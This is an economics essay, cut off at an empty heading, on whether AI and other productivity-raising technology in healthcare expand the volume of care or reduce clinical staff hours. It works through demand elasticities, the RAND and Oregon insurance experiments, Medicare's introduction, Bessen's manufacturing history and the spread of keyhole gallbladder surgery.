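# Does Productivity-Raising Technology in Healthcare Expand Care or Cut Staff?

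## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Healthcare is labour-intensive, and for decades hospitals and clinics have bought technology that lets their staff do more in an hour, such as laboratory analysers, digital X-ray systems, electronic records, dictation software and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Economists call output per hour of work, such as scans read or visits completed, labour productivity. When it rises, a health system can treat more patients, employ fewer people, bill more for the same care, or let its staff finish on time. Doctors, hospital executives and economists disagree about which of these AI will bring, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "more work" or "fewer jobs".

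In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress in September 2025, Deena Mousa, a lead researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that technology expands care in radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images. When radiologists read faster, she argues, doctors get answers sooner and order more scans, so "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become". She cites the switch from film to digital images, during which imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008 and, she writes, no radiologists lost their jobs. She also argues that AI tools do worse in hospitals than on test sets, that regulators and insurers resist machines working unsupervised, and that radiologists spend only a minority of their day reading images. Any of these would protect jobs even if doctors ordered no extra scans, so healthy employment in radiology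 does not by itself confirm the claim about demand.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the United States, drew the opposite conclusion at a panel on 25 March 2026. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace …* quotes him as saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," provided that hospitals took on the regulatory work. He proposed that software read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, which could bring hospitals "major savings". Katz also expects more women to get screened, so he does not treat more care and fewer staff as alternatives. The San Diego radiologist Mohammed Suhail replied that AI-only readings would injure and kill patients, a safety objection that does not address the question of demand.

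Bob Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, partly holds both views. In Tradeoffs' interview *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’* (2026), he described health systems that can neither afford nor find all the people they want to hire, but he expected plenty of jobs for radiologists even if AI made them 50% more productive. These statements are compatible because they mostly concern different workers. Wachter sees the savings in billing offices, call centres and care coordination. He cites estimates that administration accounts for 30% of healthcare costs, and can imagine AI removing a third of that.

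### Five outcomes

The phrase "more care or fewer staff" conflates five quantities. Volume is the number of services delivered, such as scans, visits or tests. Hours are the working time needed to deliver them. Headcount is the number of people on the payroll, which planners usually convert into full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two half-time workers count as one. Pay is what each worker earns. Spending is price times volume, the total that patients, insurers and governments pay.

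Volume, hours, headcount, dismissals and pay can each change without the others. Volume can grow while hours shrink if productivity grows faster than volume. Hours on one task can shrink while headcount stays the same, because clinicians have other work. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Cutting reading time by a third would free about 12% of their week, which a department could use for teaching and talking to colleagues, or it could employ roughly one in eight fewer radiologists. Headcount can also fall without dismissals if managers leave vacancies open. Pay depends on how scarce the staff are, and since training a specialist takes many years, a surge in demand may raise salaries long before it raises staff numbers.

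Spending is the quantity people most often get wrong. When asked whether AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, would cut national health spending, Wachter said he did not know. He thought his health system would probably either keep the saved minutes or add one patient to his schedule each day. If it added the patient, volume would rise, hours and headcount would stay the same, and whoever pays for visits would pay for one more.

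### From productivity to hours

People who expect more work often invoke the Jevons paradox. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that burning coal more efficiently would raise Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power would find more uses. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) quotes him calling the contrary belief "wholly a confusion of ideas". In healthcare the scarce resource is clinicians' time, so a productivity gain in radiology leads to a Jevons paradox only if radiologists spend more total hours reading scans. A few more scans are not enough, since almost anything sells a little better when it gets cheaper.

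Hours worked equal the volume of care divided by productivity. If radiologists read twice as many scans an hour and doctors order twice as many, reading hours stay the same; if orders less than double, hours fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same condition for AI in general: employment can grow where demand for the output grows at least as much as productivity, and may shrink where it does not.

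Whether volume keeps up depends on three further quantities. Take a small productivity gain for one group of staff, say 1%.

1. The labour cost of that group per service falls by about 1%. If their labour makes up a share *s* of the service's whole cost, the whole cost falls by *s* × 1%.
2. Some fraction of this saving reaches the buyer as a lower price. Economists call the fraction pass-through, written φ here, so the price falls by φ × *s* × 1%.
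3. Buyers respond to the lower price. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage change in the quantity used for a 1% change in price, given here as a positive number. Volume rises by ε × φ × *s* × 1%.

Subtracting the productivity gain from the volume gain leaves the change in hours:

% change in hours ≈ (ε·φ·*s* − 1) × % change in productivity

Hours rise only if ε·φ·*s* exceeds one. Since *s* cannot exceed one, and φ seldom does, an elasticity (ε) just above one is rarely enough. If a group's labour makes up a fifth of the cost (*s* = 0.2) and the buyer gets the whole saving (φ = 1), ε has to exceed five. The formula also leaves out the price of the technology, which would reduce the saving.

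Suppose that software raises radiologists' reading productivity by 50%. That is generous, since the same safety report puts most gains from AI in real workplaces at 15% to 30%. Assume also that reading is 20% of the cost of a scan, that pass-through is full, and that ε is 0.2. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care*, by Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, estimated ε at about that value from a randomised experiment. A 50% change is too large for the approximation, so it is better to calculate the effects directly. Each scan now takes two-thirds of the old reading time. Reading cost per scan falls by a third, the cost and price of the scan fall by 6.7%, and volume rises by 1.4%. Total reading hours fall by 32%, to 1.014 ÷ 1.5, or 0.68, of their previous level.

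If buyers did not respond to the lower price, clinicians' hours would fall by 33%, so cheaper scans reduce the drop by about one percentage point. Lower prices alone would keep hours level only if the elasticity were almost six. The small cost share explains only part of this. For a service that consisted only of the clinician's time, the same gain with the same elasticity would cut the price by a third, and hours would still fall by 28%. The technologists who operate the scanners would work 1.4% more hours, because the software does not change their own productivity.

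### Queues and waiting

The result changes when there is a backlog, meaning care that doctors have ordered or patients need but that hasn't been delivered because staff or equipment are short. If the same department has a backlog of unread scans, radiologists who work 50% faster read 50% more scans in unchanged hours, and nobody's job is at risk until the backlog is gone. Price elasticity plays no part, because doctors ordered these scans at the old price.

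How long a backlog keeps radiologists' hours from falling depends much more on the rate of new orders than on the size of the backlog. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, mentions hospitals and imaging centres with backlogs of more than a month. If new orders arrive exactly as fast as radiologists used to read, a department that becomes 50% faster gains half a month's work every month and clears a one-month backlog in two months. Reading hours then drop by a third. If orders had been arriving 20% faster than staff could handle them, the backlog would take a little over three months to clear, and hours would settle at 80% of their old level. Only a department whose orders ran at least 50% above its old capacity would permanently need all its old hours. For hours to hold up, reading must also be the bottleneck, since faster reading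 adds no volume where scanners or technologists are in short supply.

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to the technology. If an ageing population adds 3% to orders every year, that growth offsets a one-off 50% productivity gain in about fourteen years. A hospital that adopts the software gradually over that time may never cut a post, but its headcount will still end up a third lower than it would have been without the technology. Stable employment is therefore weak evidence about the technology's effect on staffing without an estimate of how demand would have grown anyway.

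Queues also limit demand, much as prices do. The time price of care is the waiting and effort it requires of a patient or an ordering doctor, and for people with good insurance it can matter more than the money price. Acton (1974), in *Non-Monetary Factors in the Demand for Medical Services*, tested this on a survey of about 2,600 users of outpatient departments in New York City. Longer travel times reduced demand for free care, which was more sensitive to travel time than demand for care that patients paid for.

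Mousa's argument about radiology rests mainly on shorter waits increasing demand. Demand needs to respond less strongly to waits than to fees to keep hours level, because labour's share of the cost doesn't enter the calculation for waits. Suppose that faster reading halves the wait for a result while the fee stays the same, and that demand responds to waiting with an elasticity of 0.2, near the top of the range of estimates for hospital waiting lists that the blog Healthcare Economist gives. Volume then rises 15% and hours fall 23%. Keeping hours level would take an elasticity of about 0.6, a tenth of what would be needed for fees. That is still about three times the estimate, but Mousa's account is more plausible for waiting than for fees.

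In all four cases below, radiologists read 50% faster.

| Case | Price | Volume | Reading hours | Spending on scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer gets the whole saving, no queue | −6.7% | +1.4% | −32% | −5.4% |
| Hospital keeps the saving, no queue | 0 | 0 | −33% | 0 |
| Hospital keeps the saving, waiting time halves | 0 | +15% | −23% | +15% |
| Hospital keeps the saving, backlog not yet cleared | 0 | +50% | 0 | +50% |

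How a hospital uses saved hours depends a good deal on how it is paid. Under fee-for-service, an insurer or patient pays for each service, so a hospital with a queue has a strong incentive to use the hours to provide more services. Under prospective payment, the payer sets a fixed sum for each hospital stay in advance, based on the diagnosis. The hospital earns more from an extra admission but not from an extra scan during the stay, and it keeps whatever it saves on staff. Under a global budget (a fixed sum for the whole hospital) or capitation (a fixed sum per patient), extra services add costs but no revenue. Managers may still use the hours to shorten waiting lists because patients or ministers want them shorter. In each system, lower costs lead to lower prices only when the payer revises the fee or the budget.

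### Cotton, steel and cars

The best-known evidence that rising productivity can create jobs in the same industry comes from American manufacturing. James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) examines why employment in textiles, steel and cars grew for many decades while machines made each worker far more productive, and then fell. The US industry that wove broad cotton and synthetic fabrics went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and primary steel went from over 500,000 to 100,000. But during the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the work of making it more than tripled.

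In Bessen's model, output is *A* × *L*, where *L* is labour and *A* is output per worker. Competition pushes the price down to the wage divided by *A*. Employment is demand at that price divided by *A*, so a 1% rise in *A* changes employment by (ε − 1)%. This is the hours formula with φ and *s* both equal to one, because competition passes the whole saving to the buyer and labour is the only cost.

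The elasticity changes as the price falls. Bessen borrows an idea from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit, that people have many uses for a thing and value each differently. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but only a modest one for cotton curtains. A price cut therefore adds many uses when cloth is expensive but few once it is cheap, because by then people already buy it for most uses. If the values follow an exponential distribution, the elasticity is proportional to the price, so a steady fall in price must eventually bring it below one. Employment rises until that point and falls afterward, which produces the inverted U that Bessen was trying to explain.

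*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) covers three industries over two centuries and estimates that the price elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Bessen calls these estimates very rough. His fitted curves track consumption closely, with an R-squared of at least 0.98, but that is weaker support than it looks, because a smooth curve will usually fit a series that climbs for a century. Imports also took jobs, in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. The early part of this account is more certain than the exact figures, because jobs could not have grown alongside productivity unless demand had grown faster than productivity. Bessen concludes that today's technologies may shrink some industries and enlarge others.

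*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) reports an October 2026 simulation of a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The AI systems added 7.2 points to unemployment when the elasticity of product demand was 1.5, and almost nothing when it was between 4 and 8. The simulation has 25 firms, 300 human job-seekers and fixed wages, and Fofanah uses it to demonstrate a mechanism, not to measure any real market.

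### What carries over to healthcare

In a hospital, as in a mill, hours worked equal output divided by output per hour, so staff hours rise only if the amount of care grows by a larger proportion than productivity. Demand for care can also be saturated, since beyond some number of scans, more would do nobody any good. Bessen's condition that the machine must leave some of the work to people applies too, because if software does the whole job, demand for the product no longer creates demand for the worker. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, the elevator operator, largely to automation.

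*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) measures this second condition by the elasticity of substitution between workers and technology. At 0.5, the paper's example of a low value, the technology is of little use without the worker; at 5, employers can swap one for the other fairly freely, and may meet growing demand with technology instead of workers. Licensing lowers this elasticity in medicine. Wachter points out that nobody quite knows how to bill, or whom to sue, when no doctor has signed the note. Such rules guarantee a doctor's signature but not the hours the doctor used to spend before signing, and they could change, as Katz is asking. Licensing also limits how fast the supply of clinicians can grow, so extra demand may raise pay well before it raises headcount.

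A common reading of Bessen's work, given in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), is that it implies households want disproportionately more healthcare as they grow richer. That is an income elasticity, but the hours formula needs a price elasticity. The two are closely tied in Bessen's model, and equal under one simple assumption about the value of leisure. Insurance breaks this link because most patients, unlike Bessen's cloth buyers, do not spend their own money. A country can spend a growing share of its income on health while its insured patients barely notice what a scan costs. Bessen mentions highly elastic demand for health services only as a supposition, while warning that such markets might later saturate.

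Healthcare prices are also set differently. Competition forced the mills to pass on their savings, whereas Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, sets its fees by rule. Officials therefore decide whether to pass on savings, sometimes years after costs have fallen.

The last difference is that Bessen's model has no queues. Any customer willing to pay the posted price for cotton got it. Health systems that keep money prices low for patients often ration care by making them wait instead. A large unmet need can therefore exist alongside a very low price elasticity, because the people in the queue are already willing to pay what the care would cost them. Advocates of the expansive view usually offer evidence of unmet need, which supports a forecast of more care while the queue lasts but does not show that demand would keep growing after it cleared.

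## How much more care people use when it becomes cheaper or easier

The usual estimate of how patients respond to the price of care, an elasticity of about 0.2, comes from a large American social experiment and measures how insured patients respond to their own bills. Technology can also shorten waits or make operations less painful, and patients have sometimes responded far more strongly to those changes. Hospitals also build and hire when enough patients gain the means to pay.

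### The RAND experiment

*The Health Insurance Experiment* describes a trial that the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, ran between 1971 and 1982. RAND recruited 2,750 families with more than 7,700 members, all under 65, at six sites across the country, and randomly assigned each family to one of several kinds of insurance. People who expect to be ill choose generous insurance, so without random assignment, a comparison of plans would confuse the effect of price with the effect of illness.

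One group joined a cooperative modelled on a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that also organises its members' care. The other families, about 2,000 of them with 5,800 members, had fee-for-service insurance with coinsurance, the share of each bill that the patient pays, of 0%, 25%, 50% or 95%. A variant charged 95% for outpatient care and nothing for hospital stays. RAND capped each family's yearly payments at 5%, 10% or 15% of its income, up to a maximum of $1,000, and care was free once a family reached its cap. The 95% plan therefore worked much like a modern plan with a large deductible, the amount that a patient pays before the insurer starts paying.

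Manning and colleagues, who analysed the results, reported these averages for each person and year:

| Patient's share of the bill | Visits | People using any care | Predicted spending (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 87% | $777 |
| 25% | 3.33 | 79% | $630 |
| 50% | 3.03 | 77% | $583 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 68% | $534 |
| 95% outpatient, nothing in hospital | 3.02 | 72% | $623 |

People on the 95% cost-sharing plan spent 31% less than people with free care and made 40% fewer visits. Most of the drop in outpatient use came between free care and the 25% plan. Manning and colleagues reported that cost sharing changed how often people saw a doctor but not how intensively doctors treated them once they arrived. Patients decide whether to go, but doctors decide most of the care that follows, including scans and blood tests.

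Turning the table into an elasticity takes some care, because a percentage change from a price of zero has no meaning. Economists get around this with an arc elasticity, which measures each change against the midpoint of the two values. For the 25% and 95% plans:

1. Spending falls from $630 to $534. That is a drop of $96 against a midpoint of $582, or 16.5%.
2. The patient's share rises from 25% to 95%. That is 70 points against a midpoint of 60, or 117%.
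3. Dividing 16.5 by 117 gives 0.14.

The same method gives an elasticity of 0.10 for the step from free care to the 25% plan. Both figures are probably too low, because the method assumes that families paid the stated share all year, when many reached the cap and paid nothing afterward. On average, families on the 95% plan paid only about 31% of their bills, and families on the 25% plan about 16%. Using those shares for the step from the 25% plan to the 95% plan gives an elasticity of 0.26.

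RAND's researchers accounted for the cap on family spending by grouping claims into episodes of illness and looking at those that began while a family was still well below its limit, and so faced a known price. They estimated an elasticity of 0.17 between free care and patients paying 25% of the bill, and 0.22 between 25% and 95%. The widely cited figure of 0.2 summarizes these two estimates.

### Objections to a single number

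In *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (2013), Aviva Aron-Dine, Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein reanalyzed the original data and doubted that a single elasticity could predict how much care people use, because the price of care can change during the year under a plan with coinsurance and a cap on what patients pay. Suppose a woman on the 95% plan has an operation booked for October that will certainly take her past the cap. A $100 visit in March costs her $95 on the day, but it also brings her $95 closer to the cap, so it adds nothing to what she pays over the year. Forecasters who use the 0.2 elasticity have to assume that she considers only the price on the day. If she looks ahead, their forecast will be wrong, and the error can be large for plans whose price changes steeply during the year.

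Aron-Dine and colleagues also showed that 88% of the families offered free care completed the RAND experiment, against 63% of those offered the 95% plan. If the families who refused or left were those who expected heavy bills, the families who stayed on the 95% plan were healthier to begin with, and the measured response to price is too large. They concluded that people do use less care when they pay more, but that the size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests.

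These objections weaken forecasts about insurance design more than those about technology. When technology makes a scan cheaper, the price stays lower all year, so it matters much less how well patients anticipate later prices. Abe Dunn, an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, studied something closer to this case, using the prices that insurers negotiate with doctors and hospitals, and also estimated about 0.2. That is still a reasonable starting point for a small, uniform fall in price.

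### A lottery and a deductible

In 2008 Oregon had money to add about 10,000 people to Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. About 90,000 people signed up, so the state held a lottery. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein et al., 2012) compared lottery winners with losers, adjusting for winners who never enrolled. After about a year, Medicaid had increased outpatient visits by 35%, prescriptions by 15% and the chance of a hospital admission by 30%. The estimated increase in total spending was about 25%.

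Cholesterol checks rose by about 20%, and the share of women over 40 who had a mammogram that year rose by about 60%. *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use* (Taubman et al., 2014) found that newly insured people made 40% more emergency visits over 18 months, although many officials had hoped they would visit family doctors instead.

Spending rose by a quarter, which is a small response to a price that fell almost to zero. The midpoint method counts that fall as a 200% change, which gives an elasticity of 0.11, close to RAND's 0.10 for the step between free care and paying 25% of the bill. The comparison somewhat overstates the agreement, because the method gives 200% for any fall to zero, whatever the starting price. Uninsured people in Oregon also did not pay full price for everything, as hospitals treated some of them for free or never collected the debt.

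Zarek Brot-Goldberg, Amitabh Chandra and colleagues (2017), in *What Does a Deductible Do?*, studied what happened when care became more expensive for patients. A large American firm moved all its employees from a plan with free care to one with a high deductible, and its total health spending fell by between 11.8% and 13.8%. Spending fell because employees used less care, not because they found cheaper providers or switched to cheaper treatments. They cut imaging, some of which was probably wasteful, and preventive care, which probably was not. Even after two years, they showed no sign of shopping around for lower prices.

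The cotton mills Bessen studied had to cut their prices or lose buyers to other mills. An imaging centre that saves money with better software has much less to gain from a lower price if patients do not compare prices, so competition puts little pressure on it to pass on the saving.

Employees also responded strongly to the price they faced on the day of care, even when they were sick enough to be nearly certain of passing the deductible by December. This supports RAND's assumption, which Aron-Dine and colleagues questioned. But the same three economists, working with Mark Cullen, found in data from other employers that people do look ahead to some extent. Most patients probably respond to both the current price and the price they expect to face later in the year.

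### Scans, visits and tests

A single average hides large differences between services. Ellis, Martins and Zhu (2017), in *Health care demand elasticities by type of service*, used records covering 171 million person-months at 73 US employers between 2008 and 2014. They predicted each person's price from the average share of costs that members of the same employer's plan paid in the same month, which does not depend on that person's health. Directly comparing people who faced high and low prices would have been misleading, because sick people use up their deductible early and then pay little, so illness would look like a response to cheap care.

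Their overall elasticity was 0.44, twice RAND's. It was 0.44 for prescription drugs, 0.32 for specialist visits, 0.29 for MRI scans and 0.26 for mental health care. Emergency visits (0.04) and preventive visits (0.02) hardly responded to price. The preventive figure is hard to interpret because US law has required most private plans to cover these visits in full since 2010, which leaves little price variation to study.

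Timing may explain part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.2. These are responses within a single year, and a patient who has just used up a deductible has good reason to have an MRI in November instead of waiting until February. This changes the date of the scan but doesn't add one. A lasting price cut would give patients no reason to do this, so the monthly figures probably overstate how many extra scans cheaper technology would produce.

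The choice between these estimates hardly matters for staffing. In the earlier example of radiologists who read 50% faster, reading hours still fall by 32% with the MRI figure of 0.29, and by 31% with 0.44.

### When everyone's insurance changes at once

All of these studies compare groups of people within a health system that stays the same. RAND's families were a tiny share of the patients at any nearby hospital, so no hospital had reason to build a wing or buy a machine for them. Manning and colleagues wrote that insurance might have driven up spending after the Second World War by encouraging new technology, but that their experiment could not test this.

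Two decades later, Finkelstein (2007) tested something similar in *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance*. When Medicare began in 1966, it gave nearly every American over 65 hospital insurance. Before that, only about a quarter had meaningful coverage. In New England 49% of the elderly lacked it, compared with 88% in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, so Medicare expanded coverage much more in some regions than in others. Finkelstein used annual surveys of about 6,500 hospitals from 1948 to 1975 to test whether hospitals in the poorly insured regions departed from their earlier trend after 1965.

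Before Medicare was created in 1965, hospital admissions had been growing more slowly in poorly insured regions than elsewhere. Afterward they grew as fast or faster. Finkelstein estimates that in its first five years Medicare raised hospital spending by 37% and admissions by 32%, counting patients of all ages. The spending estimate ranges from 23% to 46% depending on the method, and the lowest figure comes from an analysis that leaves out new hospitals.

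RAND's results imply a much smaller increase:

1. Moving one person from no insurance to a plan like Medicare raises that person's hospital spending by 37%. (That this is the same number as Finkelstein's is a coincidence.)
2. Medicare did this for 75% of the elderly, so their spending should have risen by about 28%.
3. The elderly accounted for 20% of hospital spending, so the total should have risen by 5.6%.

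The actual increase was more than six times as large. RAND excluded people over 61, but the elderly would have to be implausibly sensitive to price to explain a gap that large.

One of Finkelstein's two explanations is fixed costs. A new hospital or cardiac unit covers its costs only if enough patients can afford it, and Medicare supplied those patients all at once. New hospitals account for about half of the 37%, and existing hospitals for the rest. Some evidence also suggests that Medicare sped up the spread of open-heart surgery and cardiac intensive care, but the surveys did not record either before 1965, so Finkelstein had to guess at the earlier pattern from older technologies such as recovery rooms.

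The other explanation is spillover, meaning that once a hospital has the equipment and the habits, it uses them on everyone. Between 1963 and 1970, average hospital spending rose from $281 to $919 among people aged 65 to 74, in 2000 dollars, and from $245 to $840 among people aged 55 to 64, who did not have Medicare. Relative to the younger group, spending among the elderly rose only 16%, or 30% after adjustment for differences between the groups, which is close to the increase expected from RAND. This fits spillover, but the margin of error is several times larger than the difference between the age groups, and anything else that raised hospital spending in the 1960s would produce the same pattern.

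Over the same five years, hospital employment rose by about 41% and payroll by 48%, not counting most doctors, whom hospitals did not employ directly. Employment grew faster than admissions, so hospitals used more staff per patient. Care and jobs clearly grew together, but the cause was money. No machine had made the staff faster, so demand did not have to outgrow a productivity gain for jobs to increase.

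As a crude estimate of the system-wide response, multiplying 0.2 by Finkelstein's ratio of 6.6 gives an elasticity of about 1.3. With that elasticity, reading hours in the scan example would still fall by 27%, because reading is only a fifth of the cost and so the price barely changes. For a service that consisted only of a clinician's time, a 50% productivity gain would raise hours by 13%; with an elasticity of 0.2, they would fall by 28%.

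That is close to an upper limit, because Medicare in its early years paid hospitals generously, including for new buildings, and few payers today would do the same. It also cut the patient's price for hospital care almost to zero, whereas software takes a few per cent off the cost. And hospitals in the 1960s could hire the staff they needed. Where doctors are scarce, cutting the price for everyone at once may lengthen queues more than it adds care, and the whole system would then respond less than one patient would to the same cut.

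### Gallbladder surgery

Stones in the gallbladder can cause pain, inflammation and sometimes dangerous infection. Until the late 1980s, surgeons removed the gallbladder through a long cut in the abdomen, and patients spent several days in hospital and weeks recovering at home. In laparoscopic, or keyhole, surgery, the surgeon works through a few small holes with a camera and long instruments. American surgeons adopted this method within about three years of its arrival, and many people expected it to save money.

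Legorreta, Silber and colleagues (1993), in *Increased cholecystectomy rate after the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied gallbladder removals (cholecystectomies) in the records of a large HMO. Between 1988 and 1992, the cost of each operation fell by 25.1%, while the number of operations rose by 59%, from 1.35 to 2.15 for every 1,000 members. Total spending on them rose by 11.4%. The researchers probably calculated these figures on slightly different bases, since 59% more operations at 25% less each would raise spending by 19%, but spending rose either way. They found no such rise in hernia repairs or appendix removals in the same HMO, which makes a general increase in surgery an unlikely cause.

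If the lower cost alone had drawn in the extra patients, the elasticity would be about 1.6, eight times RAND's estimate. But HMO members paid little or nothing for either operation, and most would not have known that it had become cheaper. For them, the new operation meant less pain, less scarring and less time away from work. Someone with occasional discomfort who would have put up with it rather than have the old operation could now reasonably choose surgery.

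Other places saw smaller increases. José Escarce and colleagues studied Medicare patients in Pennsylvania, and The Daily Pennsylvanian's *U prof makes important medical discovery* (1995) reported their finding that the surgery rate was stable in the years before 1989 and then rose by 22%. Patients were no older or sicker than before, but more had uncomplicated gallstones and more came in for planned surgery. Escarce and colleagues took this as a sign that surgeons were operating on milder cases. In Maryland, Claudia Steiner and colleagues (1994) found a 28% increase. The risk of dying from each operation fell by a third, but the number of deaths hardly changed because there were so many more operations.

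*Cholecystectomy also on rise in Alberta* (1996) reports that the province's rate of gallbladder removal rose only 9% between 1988–89 and 1992–93, from 23.1 to 25.1 per 10,000 people, and then dipped slightly. Alberta's rate before keyhole surgery was already higher than the American HMO's rate afterward, though this may be partly because the HMO's members were younger. Demand for the surgery is limited because each person has only one gallbladder.

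If the extra patients had been putting off the old operation, the rate of surgery should fall back once surgeons clear the backlog. If surgeons had instead lowered their threshold for operating, the rate should stay high. One small dip in Alberta is weak evidence for a backlog. In Ontario, severe gallstone disease was 10% less common in 1992–2000 than in 1988–91, entirely because acute inflammation of the gallbladder fell by 18%, so at least some of the additional operations prevented emergencies.

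### What happened to surgeons and wards

Keyhole surgery did not make surgeons faster, and in the early years, while they were learning it, it often took them longer than the open operation. If each operation took as long as before, surgeons' hours on it would have risen in line with the number of operations, by 9% in Alberta and by 59% in the HMO. These surgeons had more work because the technology made the result more attractive to patients without raising surgeons' productivity.

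Keyhole surgery can still reduce the total time patients spend on wards, even when more people have operations. Frederik Keus and colleagues (2006) pooled 38 randomised trials in a review for the Cochrane Collaboration and found that keyhole patients left hospital three days sooner than open-surgery patients and recovered about three weeks faster. If a typical stay fell from five days to two, gallbladder patients would spend 51% fewer total days in hospital with 22% more operations, and 36% fewer with 59% more. Operations would have to increase by 150% to keep the beds as full as before, and none of these studies found an increase close to that.

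Nurses' hours will have fallen by less than the number of days, because the days cut were the last ones of each stay, when patients need the least attention, and the busy hours around the operation remained. We also can't tell from shorter stays whether any nurse lost a job, because a hospital with a queue could put other patients in the empty beds. But the example shows how one technology can raise the volume of care, total spending and surgeons' hours while cutting nurses' hours in the same hospital.

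Cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the clouded lens of the eye, changed more. Patients once spent days in a hospital bed afterward. Now the operation takes well under half an hour, patients usually go home within hours, and surgeons operate on people with much milder vision loss than they once required. The number of operations has grown enormously, but inpatient nursing for cataracts has almost disappeared because so few patients stay in the hospital. The effect on eye surgeons is harder to judge than in the gallbladder case because the time they spend on each operation also fell.

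### Khullar's argument

Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* summarises an August 2026 New England Journal of Medicine article by Dhruv Khullar, a physician who studies health policy there. Khullar argues that AI could enlarge the clinical workforce, using cataract surgery and joint replacement as examples. Both operations came to take less clinical effort, became safer and allowed patients to recover sooner, so more people had them. Khullar calls this a Jevons paradox and expects that AI could do the same for other services, especially if it is priced close to what it costs to run and lowers the overall cost of care.

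He adds two arguments that do not depend on surgery. The first is that new technology also creates treatments and specialties. People who expect AI to destroy jobs often assume instead that there is a fixed amount of work to share out, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. The second is that medicine is a chain of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result. Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If AI takes over some of the steps, the ones left to people may become more valuable.

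The surgical examples are weaker support for this than they look. They show that the volume of care grew, but not that clinicians' total hours did. For cataracts, total hours may not have grown, because each operation also became quicker. Several things also changed at once in these examples, and in gallbladder surgery the easier recovery explains the increase in operations much better than the lower cost does. Most of the AI that hospitals now buy reads images, drafts notes or handles bills, which leaves the patient's experience of the scan or visit much the same. If such tools expand care by lowering its cost, as Khullar suggests, the relevant evidence is RAND's, and it points to a small effect.

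The lump of labour argument is right that we should not assume the amount of care is fixed, but it does not follow that care will grow faster than productivity. The O-ring argument seems to me the strongest of the three because it holds even if demand does not grow, although it has more to do with the pay of the people who remain than with how many of them there will be.

AI could also expand care without any fall in price, by finding more care to provide. Nitzan Anav, who heads longevity medicine at the Israeli health fund Maccabi, argues this in The Jerusalem Post's *AI will not replace the doctor*. Anav imagines software that continuously reads every member's records, looks for gaps in prevention and suggests what to do next, which doctors have never had time to do for a whole population. There is some evidence that AI tends to recommend more care. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by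 large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, describes a comparison on 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. These were only recommendations, and in practice a doctor could decline to order the tests or an insurer could refuse to pay for them. Still, this seems a more promising way for AI to create work for clinicians than cheaper scans.

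### Bills, waits and unpleasantness

For a technology that provides the same care at lower cost, the relevant elasticity is the one for bills, about 0.2, or up to 0.4 on higher estimates. It applies only when the saving reaches someone who decides how much care to use. If a fee falls by 6.7%, a patient who pays 20% of each bill also pays 6.7% less. A patient who pays a flat $30 a visit, or who has reached the annual cap on their payments, pays the same as before, as does anyone in a country where care is free. The better a population's insurance, the less a lower cost increases the number of patients who seek care. Governments and insurers may decide to buy more care with what they save, but patients' elasticities do not predict that budget decision.

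Estimates of how strongly demand responds to shorter hospital waiting times also reach only about 0.2, but labour's small share of the cost does not dilute this effect. Convenience can matter much more for minor illness. *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (Ashwood and colleagues, 2017) studied Californians who could consult a doctor by phone or video about coughs, colds and similar complaints. Only 12% of these consultations replaced a visit to a clinic or an emergency department, and the rest were new. Each consultation was cheaper than a visit, yet spending on these illnesses rose by about $45 a year for each person who used the service. People with a cold have usually decided that a doctor isn't worth the trip, so removing the trip changes their decision. Most people waiting for a hip replacement would have the operation anyway.

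Price and waiting time don't capture a procedure becoming less painful or risky, so the best guide to how much more people will use it is what happened with similar procedures. After keyhole surgery was introduced, gallbladder removals rose by between 9% (Alberta) and 59% (the HMO) in about four years, and most of that was probably a one-time increase. If the technology doesn't make clinicians faster, as was the case for surgeons with keyhole surgery, any such increase means more work for them. If it also makes them 50% faster, their hours would rise by only 6% with the HMO's increase and fall by 27% with Alberta's.

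## Medicare's payment rules and staffing

Whether extra care brings in extra money partly determines how many appointments doctors offer and which patients hospitals admit. Medicare, the largest single buyer of American healthcare, pays doctors a fee for each service and most hospitals a fixed sum for each inpatient stay. Hospitals in Maryland operate under an annual budget instead.

### What a hospital does with a saved hour

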